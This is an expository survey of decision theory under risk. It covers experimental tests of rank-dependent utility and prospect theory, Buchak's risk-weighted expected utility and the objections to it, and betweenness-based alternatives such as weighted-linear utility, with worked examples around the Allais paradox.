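People can depart from expected utility without using rank-dependent weights. Fehr-Duda and Epper note that fear of disappointment could also explain the common-ratio choices, because losing a gamble with a 98 per cent chance of winning is worse than losing a long shot. A direct test of rank dependence has to examine the comonotonic independence axiom, under which changing a prize that two gambles share can affect the preference between them only if it alters the ranking of outcomes.

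*Comonotonic Independence* (Wakker, Erev and Weber, 1994) tested rank-dependent utility against expected utility. In the experiment, 84 psychology students chose between the gambles in each of 64 pairs, then played one of their chosen gambles for real money. A card drawn from a deck of 100 determined the prize. In one pair, gamble A paid $2 on every card, while gamble B paid $2 on cards 1 to 50, nothing on cards 51 to 60 and $3 on cards 61 to 100. If both gambles instead paid $5 on cards 1 to 50, that prize would be B's highest rather than its middle one, so rank-dependent utility would allow the preference between A and B to change. Raising the $5 to $6 would not alter the ranking, so rank-dependent utility would rule out a further change. Expected utility rules out both changes.

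If ranks matter, people should follow comonotonic independence better than full independence. They did so in the Allais-type choices that the experimenters included as a check. But most of the experiment used gambles without a sure option, and in those choices people followed comonotonic independence no better than full independence. The result did not depend on a single way of presenting the gambles, since each student saw them in one of four displays, some with the probabilities written out and one with a diagram.

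Wakker and colleagues had expected the opposite. They concluded that rank-dependent utility in its general form does not describe choices better than expected utility, and that its supporters would have to identify the special cases in which it does. The experiment was small and covered only gains with known probabilities, so it can't show that ranks never matter, but it suggests that much of the theory's success with the Allais choices comes from the special treatment of certainty. Wakker and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Camerer and by Camerer and Ho that strongly favoured rank dependence over its main rivals, the theories based on betweenness. Betweenness is the rule that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either. Rank dependence may therefore be the best alternative to expected utility and still add little to it in ordinary choices between risky options.

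### Noise, difficulty and gambles without risk

Another explanation for the inverse S is that people are uncertain how to value a gamble. Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023) call this cognitive uncertainty and link it to a tendency to respond too little to changes in the details of a problem. Suppose someone's vague first guess is that a chance of $100 is worth $40, and they move only two thirds of the way from that guess to the gamble's average payout. They will value a 10 per cent chance at $20 and a 90 per cent chance at about $73. If utility equals money, Tversky and Kahneman's weights give almost the same valuations, $18.60 and $71.20. An observer who saw only these valuations could not tell whether the person liked long shots or was unsure of the arithmetic.

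Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate the two by removing the risk. The 184 participants in the main experiment put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 with $25 in each and 10 empty. In the lottery version, the payment was the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, it was the total in all the boxes divided by 100, here $22.50 for certain. Valuing this mirror at anything other than $22.50 can only lose money, whatever one's attitude to risk. Every participant valued both versions, in random order.

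The fourfold pattern was about 97 per cent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong. Participants who showed these patterns strongly in one version tended to show them strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14 per cent showed them in the lotteries but not in the mirrors. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely systematic mistakes, made because lotteries are hard to value, and that policymakers should not treat them as preferences. Switching to another standard method of asking participants for their valuations changed those valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

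Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and blamed a confusing design. Three quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Those who made no errors mostly valued the mirrors correctly and valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. The others chose dominated options 5 to 10 times as often as participants in previous studies. In a later summary, *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, Wu (2025) adds that noisy valuations can create a false fourfold pattern. For example, random answers between $0 and $25 average $12.50, which is too much for a mirror worth $2.50 and too little for one worth $22.50.

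In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea denied having rejected prospect theory as a description of behaviour. On this view, the question is what the theory describes. Oprea also argued that comprehension errors identify inattentive people, who take the same shortcuts with and without risk, and that feedback on the questions had corrected the misunderstandings.

Bernheim and colleagues tested both arguments. In one of their experiments, 1,200 people made choices in a format close to Oprea's. The table shows how often they chose the safe option, or its counterpart in the riskless tasks, when that option required no calculation. It also shows the common-ratio effect, which is the number of percentage points this share fell in the scaled-down tasks. Because the experimenters balanced the options, someone who always chose the higher average payout would take the safe option half the time.

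| Comprehension errors | Safe, with risk | Common-ratio effect, with risk | "Safe", without risk | Common-ratio effect, without risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 16 | 49% | 0 |
| Some | 75% | 10 | 58% | 4 |

Participants who understood the instructions thus showed the usual patterns when there was risk, but not when there was none. Their patterns with risk were slightly stronger, whereas they should have been weaker if comprehension errors merely identified people who take shortcuts. In the main experiment, participants who failed the comprehension questions were more likely to wrongly describe riskless options as risky later, despite the feedback. Participants chose the "safe" option 71 per cent of the time when they made that mistake, and 53 per cent when they did not. Many people seem to have applied their ordinary attitudes to risk to tasks that involved no risk.

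This is strong evidence against treating the similarity between lotteries and mirrors as proof of error. But Bernheim and colleagues studied choices that reveal risk aversion and the common-ratio effect, not the whole fourfold pattern. In the experiment shown in the table, only a quarter of the participants made no comprehension errors. People who understand the payoffs can also make other mistakes. In the riskless tasks of the main experiment, about a quarter of the wrong choices came from participants who had described both options correctly.

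They also questioned whether low confidence is a sign of error. When participants rated their confidence below 50 on a 100-point scale, they chose the safe option 43 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for their other choices, and the common-ratio effect was reversed. If uncertainty about their own judgement produced the usual patterns, those patterns should be stronger in these choices. In a follow-up with 600 people, Bernheim and colleagues asked why participants were less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, the top reason, alone or tied, was that the chosen option was itself risky. Reasons that imply a poor decision, such as relying on a doubtful shortcut, ranked first in only 22 per cent of cases. These results mean that confidence ratings are an unreliable test of whether a choice was a mistake, though they do not rule out the link that Enke and Graeber proposed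 between low confidence and weak responses to probabilities.

### Do people stand by their choices?

One way to find out whether people endorse their departures from expected utility is to show them the rule they have broken. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 participants, mainly undergraduates. They first explained six rules, using coloured circles to stand for lotteries, and asked participants whether they wanted each rule to choose for them or preferred to choose themselves. Participants then made 33 choices among lotteries selected to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict unresolved, and any of these decisions could affect their payment.

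In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 83 per cent of participants accepted the independence axiom. Three quarters of those who accepted it then broke it at least once, and accepting a rule did not make people any less likely to break it. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included a reversed version of each rule to check whether participants would accept anything they were offered. Only 14 per cent accepted reversed independence, under which mixing two lotteries with a third always reverses the preference between them.

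The table shows what participants did about the conflicts. Under branch independence, replacing a part shared by two lotteries never changes the preference between them. Allais's choices between A and B and between C and D test this form of independence. The online rows come from a follow-up with 500 people. In the few remaining cases, participants changed their choices and either still broke the rule or also dropped it.

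| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Reversed independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, participants brought their choices into line with independence about twice as often as they gave up the axiom. This supports the view that some violations are mistakes by people's own standards. But participants corrected only a third of the violations, a far smaller share than for transitivity. They may not have endorsed the conflicts they left alone, since they also left about half of their violations of stochastic dominance, a rule that 90 per cent had accepted. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest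 that fatigue played a part, and that people may find it hard to see how rules about mixtures apply to their choices.

The online results weaken the case for treating corrections as endorsements of independence. Participants who had accepted reversed independence changed their choices to fit it just as often as others changed theirs to fit the real axiom. Some people may just follow whatever rule they have accepted. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested whether the online participants check their first, intuitive answers. Those with below-average scores changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped the axiom (36 per cent against 17). Those with above-average scores did the two about equally often (27 per cent against 30). So there is no sign that more reflective people are keener to obey the axiom.

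*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports more deliberate violations and concludes that worries about bias in Nielsen and Rehbeck's method are well founded. It tests four rules, which are stochastic dominance, transitivity, branch independence and consistency (making the same choice each time a problem is repeated). Acceptance of the rules ranged from about 40 per cent to above 80 per cent. About a quarter of the cases were violations with a clear interpretation, and nearly 70 per cent of these were intentional. The researchers could classify about half of the participants. Of these, 52 per cent intentionally broke at least one of the four rules, 24 per cent broke rules only by mistake and 24 per cent never broke any. These totals combine rules as different as transitivity and branch independence, so they do not show how many people would defend the Allais choices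 in particular.

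## Can it be rational to weight probabilities?

Experiments can show how people choose and whether they stand by their choices, but not whether they ought to choose differently. Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person can prefer A to B and D to C in Allais's problem. Her risk-weighted expected utility theory uses the rank-dependent formula, but the weighting function w represents a considered attitude to risk, not a tendency to misjudge probabilities.

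### A third attitude

Buchak starts from instrumental rationality, which is the taking of suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. In expected utility theory, what an agent should do depends on two attitudes, its utilities and its probabilities. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak adds a third, which is how much the agent takes into account what happens if things go badly compared with what happens if they go well.

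Suppose someone has to choose between a job she will certainly quite like and one she may love or hate. She may know how much she would value each outcome and how likely each is, and still have to decide whether to make sure of something good or try for something better. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* quotes Buchak's description of this as deciding what strategy to take towards one's ends as a whole. In Buchak's view, instrumental rationality leaves that decision to the agent, whereas expected utility theory requires everyone to give equally likely outcomes equal weight. The average is a good guide for a person who will face the same gamble hundreds of times, but someone who faces it once will get one of the outcomes, not the average.

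Instrumental rationality does require a gamble to become more attractive if some of its possible outcomes improve and none gets worse. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that this is why Buchak requires w to rise all the way from 0 to 1. She does not require an outcome's weight to be proportional to its probability, but maximising expected utility remains permissible because w(p) = p is one of the allowed attitudes. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, a review of the book, Ahmed describes her position as the claim that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preference but not necessary.

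Buchak's usual example is an agent called Rhoda, whose weighting function is w(p) = p². Rhoda values any gamble as if she had to play it twice and keep the worse result. She values an even chance of 100 or 0 at 25, because the worse of two results is 100 only a quarter of the time. She gives the bad outcome three times as much weight as the good one, even though she thinks they are equally likely and would bet on either side of the coin at the same price.

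Some people's reasons for the Allais choices fit this picture. *Replies to Commentators* (Buchak 2017) cites a 1968 experiment by MacCrimmon, who asked participants which of two prepared arguments was more logical. One was for the sure-thing principle. The other was for choosing A because it was safer than B, and D because C and D would both probably yield nothing, so one might as well try for the larger prize. In the first round, 80 per cent of participants preferred the second argument, although only 40 per cent had made the Allais choices. In another round, with a less numerical presentation, 50 per cent preferred the second argument.

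The philosopher James Joyce instead attributes the Allais choices to two irrational tendencies. He thinks people treat the sure million as already theirs, and loss aversion then makes getting nothing seem worse. Buchak accepts that this may be true of some people. In a small study by Oliver (2003), 14 of 38 participants made the Allais choices with health outcomes in place of money, and seven of those 14 explained both choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two like Joyce's, and three mixed the two. Buchak's theory can justify the choices only for people who make them for the reasons it describes.

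### Rabin's theorem

Expected utility theorists already explain caution by a concave utility function. A theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000 makes this explanation hard to accept for small bets. In one example that Armendt repeats, an agent would refuse a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 at any level of wealth. If a concave utility function is the whole explanation, the agent must also refuse any coin toss that could lose it $1,000, no matter how much it could win.

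A rough version of the proof shows where this comes from. An agent with wealth x refuses the toss when the next $110 would add less utility than the last $100 did. Write u′ for the utility of one extra dollar, which falls as wealth rises. The next $110 add at least 110 × u′(x + 110), and the last $100 added at most 100 × u′(x − 100), so

110 × u′(x + 110) < 100 × u′(x − 100).

An extra dollar therefore loses at least one eleventh of its utility whenever wealth rises by $210. If the agent refuses the toss at every level of wealth, these falls compound, and after a rise of $21,000 an extra dollar has less than a ten-thousandth of the utility it had at the start. A gain of any size, however large, then adds at most

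210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310

times the utility of a dollar at current wealth. In the other direction, each dollar lost costs more than the one before, and a loss of $1,650 already costs more than 2,310 times that amount. So the agent would not risk $1,650 on a coin toss to win a billion. Rabin's more careful calculation lowers the $1,650 to $1,000.

Weighting the probabilities avoids this result. If utility equals money and an even chance of the better outcome has a weight of 0.45, the toss for $110 is worth −100 + 0.45 × 210 = −$5.50 at any level of wealth, so the agent refuses it. But the same agent would accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning anything above about $1,222.

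Armendt thinks the theorem is less of a problem for expected utility theory than it seems. It is a problem for economists who use one utility curve for a whole population, rich and poor. But for a single person at a single time, the premise is about what she now thinks she should do at levels of wealth she does not have. Armendt might refuse the toss today, but would take it with an extra $100,000 in the bank. Rabin also has versions with weaker premises. For example, someone who refuses a toss to win $105 or lose $100 at all levels of wealth up to $350,000 must, at $340,000, refuse to risk $4,000 to win $635,670. Armendt replies that even this range probably includes levels at which a person would accept the small bet. The theorem is therefore a reason to doubt that curved utility explains all caution about small bets, but it doesn't rule out that explanation for a person whose caution disappears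 as she imagines herself richer.

Buchak's theory carries caution from small bets to large ones in proportion to the stakes. Armendt does not claim that the theorem refutes the theory, but he asks why caution should carry over at all. One gamble might be between utilities of +10 and −10, roughly like winning or losing $100. Another might be between plus and minus one billion, where the bad outcome is something like a slow death by torture. If the probabilities are the same, Buchak's theory requires the same weights in both. A person who was more cautious about torture couldn't explain this by the shape of her utility curve, because the stakes are already in units of utility. Armendt compares the theory to a traffic law that lets drivers depart from the speed limit however they like, as long as they always do it in the same way.

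According to Armendt, Buchak answers that if agents had different attitudes for different kinds of choice, it would be hard to explain how they compare gambles of different kinds. Armendt is not convinced that being allowed to vary one's caution would amount to having several standards. But a single w has a practical advantage. If w could change with the stakes, an observer could attribute almost any pattern of caution to either w or u, and could no longer tell from choices how much of it belongs to each.

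### How cautious can a rational agent be?

Buchak sets no upper limit on how cautious a single weighting function can be. The extreme case is maximin, the rule of choosing the gamble whose worst outcome is best. An agent whose w(p) is 0 for every p below 1 follows this rule, but it is indifferent between a 1 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of a fortune if it otherwise gets nothing. This violates stochastic dominance and the requirement that every improvement should count.

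Easwaran avoids the problem by letting w rise to infinity as p approaches 1, as with w(p) = −ln(1 − p). The worst outcome of every gamble then has infinite weight, and the others have finite weights. If two gambles have different worst outcomes, the agent prefers the one whose worst outcome is better, whatever the other outcomes are. If the worst outcomes have the same utility, the agent compares the gambles by the weighted utilities of the remaining outcomes, so a better chance of something good still counts.

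For example, one gamble gives an even chance of utility 2 or 0, and another gives equal chances of 2, x and 0. An expected utility maximiser considers them equally good when x = 1. An agent with Easwaran's function considers them equally good when x = 0.83, because the second gamble has a smaller chance of 0.

Easwaran's rule has strange consequences for very small risks. Suppose that death has utility 0 and survival has utility 1. Halving the chance of death then adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the value of a gamble, whether the chance falls from 50 to 25 per cent or from two in a million to one in a million. The agent would choose an option with no risk of death over any prize that carried even the slightest risk. The rule breaks two of Buchak's axioms, which prevent outcomes from having infinite weight. The cruder version of maximin breaks those two and four more. An agent can therefore be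 infinitely cautious and still count every improvement, but cannot also satisfy all of Buchak's axioms.

### Redescribing the outcomes

Defenders of expected utility can try to accommodate the Allais choices without changing the formula. Getting nothing after refusing a sure $1 million may be much worse than getting nothing after choosing between two gambles that would probably pay nothing. If so, "nothing" is a different outcome in B and in D, and the proof that no utility function fits both choices fails, because it uses the same utility for both outcomes. With utilities of 0 for nothing in C or D, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million, an expected utility maximiser prefers D to C, and also prefers A to B if nothing in B has a utility below −9.

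This is a good explanation for people who would feel that much regret, but it doesn't cover someone who makes the Allais choices and would be equally disappointed in both cases. A theorist could still separate the outcomes for that person, but splitting outcomes whenever a choice fails to fit would leave the axioms with no content. If each prize counts as a different outcome in every gamble that offers it, any ranking of gambles fits expected utility. One can give each gamble a number that matches its place in the ranking, then choose utilities for its outcomes that average to that number under any probabilities. Even someone who preferred a sure $1 to a sure $2 would maximise expected utility, and an observer could learn nothing from one choice about what the person would do in another.

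Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, defends a form of redescription that avoids this, and the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* explains it. Utility attaches to an outcome together with the gamble that produced it, and a fixed rule determines its value. It is the utility the outcome would have if it were certain, multiplied by the outcome's rank-dependent weight and divided by its probability. Here is the calculation for one of Rhoda's gambles.

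| Outcome | Probability | Utility if certain | Weight | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.3 | 3 | 0.51 | 5.1 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 5 | 0.33 | 5.5 |
| Best | 0.4 | 6 | 0.16 | 2.4 |

Averaging the new utilities with the ordinary probabilities gives 4.14, the same value that Buchak's formula gives for the original utilities. The two calculations agree for every gamble, so Rhoda does maximise expected utility, using the new utilities. Pettigrew also offers a reason why the new utilities should differ from the old ones. A cautious person might value the worst outcome of a gamble more than the same outcome as a certain gift, because she was always sure of at least that much and had a chance of more. She might value the best outcome less than if it had been a certain gift, because she knows that she was lucky to get it.

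Buchak objects that the new utilities mix means with ends, because an agent reasoning about means should value the outcomes first and then use those values to judge the gambles. Pettigrew answers that people do care how outcomes come about, and borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone thinks a death is worse if she does the killing than if someone else does. That seems reasonable for killing, but it is less obvious that the value of $1 million depends in the same way on which lottery it came from.

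Buchak also finds a technical fault in Pettigrew's rule, because its ranking of outcomes depends on the arbitrary zero of the original utility scale. Subtracting 3 from each of Rhoda's original utilities gives 0, 2 and 3 without changing her preferences. Pettigrew's rule then gives new utilities of 0, 2.2 and 1.2, so the worst outcome, which used to rank above the best, now ranks below it. Subtracting 5 instead gives new utilities of −3.4, 0 and 0.4, which puts the best outcome at the top. All three sets of new utilities represent the same choices between gambles, so we can't use them to work out which of the redescribed outcomes Rhoda prefers. The sums still agree with Buchak's formula, but calculating the new utilities requires Rhoda's weighting function, so Pettigrew has moved her attitude to risk into the utilities without removing the need for it.

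### The value of a gamble as an estimate

Pettigrew also supports the expected utility formula by arguing, in the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality II*, that an agent should rank its options by its best estimates of how much utility they will produce. Someone who wants only wine and takes the bottle she estimates to hold less seems irrational. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti supports using probability-weighted averages as the estimates. If we measure errors by their squares, then for any other set of estimates there is another set that is closer to the truth however things turn out, but no set is closer than the averages in every case.

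Buchak illustrates the argument with a fair coin and three options.

| Option | Utility if heads | Utility if tails | Expected utility | Rhoda's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 100 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Don't bet | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the coin lands heads, the expected utilities are wrong by 50, 50 and 0, and the squares of these errors add up to 5,000. Rhoda's values are wrong by 75, 25 and 0, and the squares add up to 6,250. The totals are the same if the coin lands tails, so Rhoda's numbers are further from the truth either way.

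The result does not mean that Rhoda chooses badly, because she declines to bet and neither bet is sure to do better than that. Buchak replies that Rhoda also has no reason to measure errors this way, because accuracy about bad results matters more to her than accuracy about good ones. Suppose errors count three times as much when a bet loses as when it wins. Rhoda's total becomes 75² + 3 × 25² = 7,500, and the total for the expected utilities becomes 50² + 3 × 50² = 10,000. Her numbers are now more accurate, whichever way the coin lands. So choosing a measure of error amounts to choosing between the two theories.

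Buchak answers more generally that decision theory should compare options as means to an agent's ends, and need not predict how well each will turn out. She admits that she therefore can't describe an agent as simply trying to estimate the value of its options accurately, in a sense of accuracy that doesn't depend on whether a result is good or bad. Someone who thinks that an option's value just is such an estimate will see this as a decisive objection. Buchak's defenders have to say that the wine example is misleading, because a person choosing between uncertain quantities may care about more than her best estimate of each.

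### Money prizes as gambles

The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg question whether Buchak's theory yields the Allais choices. People want money for what it will bring them, and nobody knows what that will be. A millionaire may fall ill, lose the money or have a wonderful life, so a sure million is itself a gamble. Expected utility theorists can ignore this, because they can replace any part of a gamble with its expected utility and get the same total. In Buchak's theory, such a replacement can change the gamble's value. With utility equal to money, Rhoda values equal chances of $10, $20 and $30 at about $15.56. An even chance of $10 or $20 is worth $12.50 to her, but replacing both of those prizes with $12.50 lowers the value of the whole gamble to about $14.44. Buchak agrees that the theory therefore applies only to final outcomes, whose value to the agent depends on nothing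 further.

Thoma and Weisberg replaced each Allais prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. When the standard deviation was 0.2, Rhoda valued A at 0.887 and B at 0.900, so she no longer chose A, the sure $1 million. This happens because she values a gamble by the worse of two results. In A, both results are lives with $1 million, and the worse of them is usually a little disappointing. In B, there is an 18 per cent chance that one result is a life with $5 million and the other a life with $1 million. The worse result is then almost always the life with $1 million, which is, on average, no worse than a typical life with $1 million. The chance of $5 million therefore also gives Rhoda some protection against bad luck.

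Buchak reports that making Rhoda more cautious did not help, because no weighting function of the form w(p) = pˣ gave the Allais choices when the standard deviation was 0.2 or more. At 0.1, values of x from 2.05 to 2.9 did give them. But a standard deviation that small means Rhoda must think there is less than one chance in 10²³ that life with the million will turn out no better than she would expect without it.

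One of Buchak's two replies was to change the model. She argued that $5 million is worth less than twice as much as $1 million to most people, and used a ratio of 1.3 instead. She also made the curves lopsided, because a million dollars protects people from the worst outcomes. Life with it should probably be very good, with a small and shrinking chance of being worse, and life without it fine, with a small chance of being great. With these changes Rhoda made the Allais choices again, and Buchak put the spread of the curves at 0.17.

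Thoma and Weisberg responded in 2019 that this figure was not the standard deviation. Making a bell curve lopsided also makes it narrower, and the standard deviation of Buchak's curves was only about 0.106. With that correction, the chance that life with the million would turn out no better than the life expected without it was about 3.4 in ten million. Weisberg's chance of dying prematurely within the year was some 4,000 times greater. They also saw no reason for the lopsided shape, since a million dollars makes excellent outcomes more likely as well as terrible ones less likely. Other curves might still rescue the Allais choices, but nobody in the exchange produced a plausible set.

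Buchak's other reply, which does not depend on the shape of the curves, is that people treat the Allais problem as a thought experiment in which the prizes stand for things that are valuable in themselves. They reason that A has a much better worst outcome than B, while C and D have the same worst outcome. The theory shows that this reasoning is consistent. If real money is always a gamble, people are wrong to apply the reasoning to money, but the reasoning is still sound.

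Thoma and Weisberg accept that Buchak's theory might be true of such idealised choices, but doubt that this would matter much, because nobody makes a choice with no other uncertainty in their life. Even a person who wins a holiday still runs the ordinary risks of living. It is also unclear why we should trust people's judgement about the idealised Allais choices if they make the same choices in real life, where the theory would count them as mistakes.

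The same problem affects the support that Buchak's theory gets from Rabin's theorem. With utility equal to money, Rhoda values a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100 at −$47.50 if she considers it alone. Now suppose that her wealth apart from the toss is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $100,000. Adding the toss raises the value of her whole position by about $4.90, nearly the toss's average gain of $5, so she should accept. The uncertainty in the rest of her finances removes almost all her caution about the small bet, but it would not do so for a bet large enough to determine how rich or poor she ended up.

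Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, similarly concludes that if rational agents apply their risk attitudes to courses of action that extend over time, Buchak's theory recommends approximately what expected utility theory does. Agents could stay cautious by considering each gamble separately, but how cautious they were would then depend on how they divided up their decisions, and w would no longer describe a stable attitude to risk.

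## Can expected utility be revised without weighting probabilities by rank?

Suppose that Rhoda, Buchak's cautious agent with w(p) = p², can choose between a sure outcome with utility 0.25 and an even chance of utilities 1 and 0. Both are worth 0.25 to her, so she doesn't mind which she gets. Now suppose that a coin toss will choose for her. She then has a 25 per cent chance of 1, a 50 per cent chance of 0.25 and a 25 per cent chance of 0, which she values at

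w(0.75) × 0.25 + w(0.25) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.1875.

Rhoda would rather have a sure outcome with utility 0.19 than a coin flip between two options she values at 0.25 each. This breaks betweenness, the rule that a random mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either. Several theories drop independence but keep betweenness, and they can explain the Allais choices without using ranks.

### The case for betweenness

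Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, finds betweenness appealing as a norm and adds two practical reasons for it. First, in some games, such as a football penalty, a player does best by choosing at random, and the proof that such games have an equilibrium requires players not to mind doing so. Rhoda would mind, because a random choice between two equally good moves is worse for her than either move. Second, an agent that preferred the random choice would have trouble over time, because it would want to toss a coin between two equally good options and then toss again once the coin had landed.

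The argument that Rhoda has nothing to lose from the coin is close to the usual argument for independence, so anyone who accepts the first and rejects the second needs a reason. Dekel's theorem suggests one. If an agent keeps betweenness and the other axioms, its utility function u(x, v) may depend on the value v of the whole lottery as well as on the outcome x. With the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, the lottery's value is the v that solves

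p₁u(x₁, v) + p₂u(x₂, v) + … + pₙu(xₙ, v) = v.

On this view, the whole lottery sets the standard by which the agent judges each outcome. Mixing a lottery with a better or worse one changes that standard, and so can change preferences, while mixing it with an equally good one leaves the standard unchanged. Buchak could still answer that Rhoda values the sure 0.25 partly because it is sure, and that the coin removes that certainty.

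Chew and Epstein (1989), in *A Unifying Approach to Axiomatic Non-expected Utility Theories*, point out that expected utility is the only theory that belongs to both the betweenness and the rank-dependent classes. *Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (2020) gives a similar result for cumulative prospect theory, where preferences that satisfy betweenness must also satisfy independence.

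Chew and Epstein compare the two families by how each weakens the sure-thing principle. Suppose that replacing the gamble on some of the tickets with a sure prize leaves a lottery equally good. The full principle requires this to remain true however the prizes on the other tickets change. Rank-dependent theories require it only when the change preserves the ranking of the prizes, and betweenness theories only when the change leaves the lottery equally good. In the Allais problem, changing the prize on tickets 12 to 100 from $1 million to nothing alters the ranking and makes the lottery much worse, so both families permit the Allais choices.

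### Weighting outcomes

The best-known betweenness theory is weighted-linear utility, which Chew and MacCrimmon introduced in 1979. Chew (1983), in *A Generalization of the Quasilinear Mean*, developed it as a new kind of average and presented the resolution of the Allais paradox as one of its testable implications. Each outcome x has a weight g(x) as well as a utility u(x), and the value of a lottery is

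V = (p₁g(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙg(xₙ)u(xₙ)) / (p₁g(x₁) + … + pₙg(xₙ)).

A student's average mark is calculated the same way when some courses carry more credits than others. If every outcome has the same weight, the formula gives expected utility.

The theory satisfies betweenness because a lottery has value V exactly when its sum of p·g·u equals V times its sum of p·g. If two lotteries satisfy this equation for the same V, so does any mixture of them, because the mixture's equation is a weighted average of theirs.

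For the Allais choices, let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.3 and weights of 5, 1 and 1.

| Lottery | Sum of p·g·u | Sum of p·g | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| B | 1.02 | 1.04 | 0.981 |
| C | 0.11 | 4.56 | 0.024 |
| D | 0.13 | 4.60 | 0.028 |

The agent prefers A to B and D to C. On tickets 1 to 11, A and C pay a sure $1 million, which has a value of 1 and a weight of 1. B and D instead offer a gamble on those tickets, with a value of only 0.867 but an average weight of 1.36 because it includes a chance of $0. This extra weight lowers the overall value of B, where the other 89 tickets pay $1 million, but raises that of D, where they pay $0. With these utilities, any weight above 3 on the $0 outcome produces the Allais pattern.

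The weights must not fall too fast as outcomes improve, or the agent will choose a dominated lottery. For example, if $1 million also had a weight of 5, a 10 per cent chance of it would be worth 0.1, while a 10 per cent chance of $5 million would still be worth only 0.028.

Other betweenness theories give the extra weight to different outcomes. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) lists weighted utility and Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion as notable examples of betweenness theories. Gul's theory gives extra weight to any outcome that is worse than the lottery as a whole, so $1 million could be a disappointment in a lottery that usually paid $5 million.

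Experiments by Camerer and Ho favoured rank dependence over betweenness, which counts against all these theories as descriptions of how people choose. But two-outcome gambles do little to distinguish betweenness theories from rank-dependent ones. *Prospect theory in betweenness form for binary lotteries* reanalyses a seminal prospect theory experiment whose evidence for probability weighting came only from such gambles, and reports that a betweenness model fits the data better than prospect theory does.

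### Weighted-linear utility as a theory of rationality

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, defend weighted-linear utility as a standard for rational choice. They argue that expected utility theory forbids reasonable preferences, and that Buchak's theory permits them only by violating betweenness, a constraint they find compelling and think philosophers have overlooked. They also object that under both theories, risk matters in the same way whether an agent gambles with loose change or millions of dollars.

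The objection about stakes is close to Armendt's, and weighted-linear utility can answer it. Armendt compares a coin toss for utilities of ±10 with one for ±1 billion, where the worst outcome is torture. Suppose the torture has a weight of 3 and the other three outcomes have a weight of 1. The small toss is then worth 0, as it is to an expected utility maximiser, but the large one is worth minus half a billion, so the agent is cautious only where something terrible could happen.

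Weighted-linear utility is also less vulnerable to the objection that money prizes are themselves gambles. Rhoda's valuation of a gamble can change when a single number replaces part of it, but in weighted-linear utility the part can always be replaced by its value and average weight. An agent can therefore treat $1 million as one outcome without listing all the lives it might lead to. But if $5 million is worth 1.3 times as much as $1 million and has the same average weight, the Allais choices require the lives that follow winning nothing to have more than three times the average weight of lives with $1 million. That is a demanding requirement, since winning nothing only leaves people with the lives they already have.

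Another drawback is that choices determine the utilities less fully than in expected utility theory, where only the zero and unit are arbitrary. An agent with utilities of 0, 1 and about 1.13, and weights of 5, 2 and 2.3, ranks every lottery over the three Allais prizes as the agent in the table does. (If V is a lottery's old value, its new value is 2V/(1 + V), which rises whenever V rises.) Their choices therefore can't show whether the step in utility from $1 million to $5 million is 30 per cent or 13 per cent as large as the step from nothing to $1 million. Anyone who wants g to describe a real attitude to risk has to say, on other grounds, which pair of utility and weight functions is right.

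Some objections to Buchak also apply here. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* treats Pettigrew's argument that an agent should rank options by its best estimates of their utility as a reason to worry about any departure from expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agents whose preferences violate the independence axiom may turn down free information, and the most widely discussed worry is whether they can keep to their plans.

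### Expected utility for small changes

Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, found that surprisingly little of economists' work would be lost if independence were false, provided that preferences are smooth. Smoothness means roughly that small shifts in probability have nearly proportional effects on a lottery's value.

An agent with smooth preferences behaves almost like an expected utility maximiser when it compares lotteries close to a given one, just as a smooth curve looks almost straight up close. The agent's local utility function measures how fast the lottery's value rises as probability moves to each outcome. This function can be different at every lottery.

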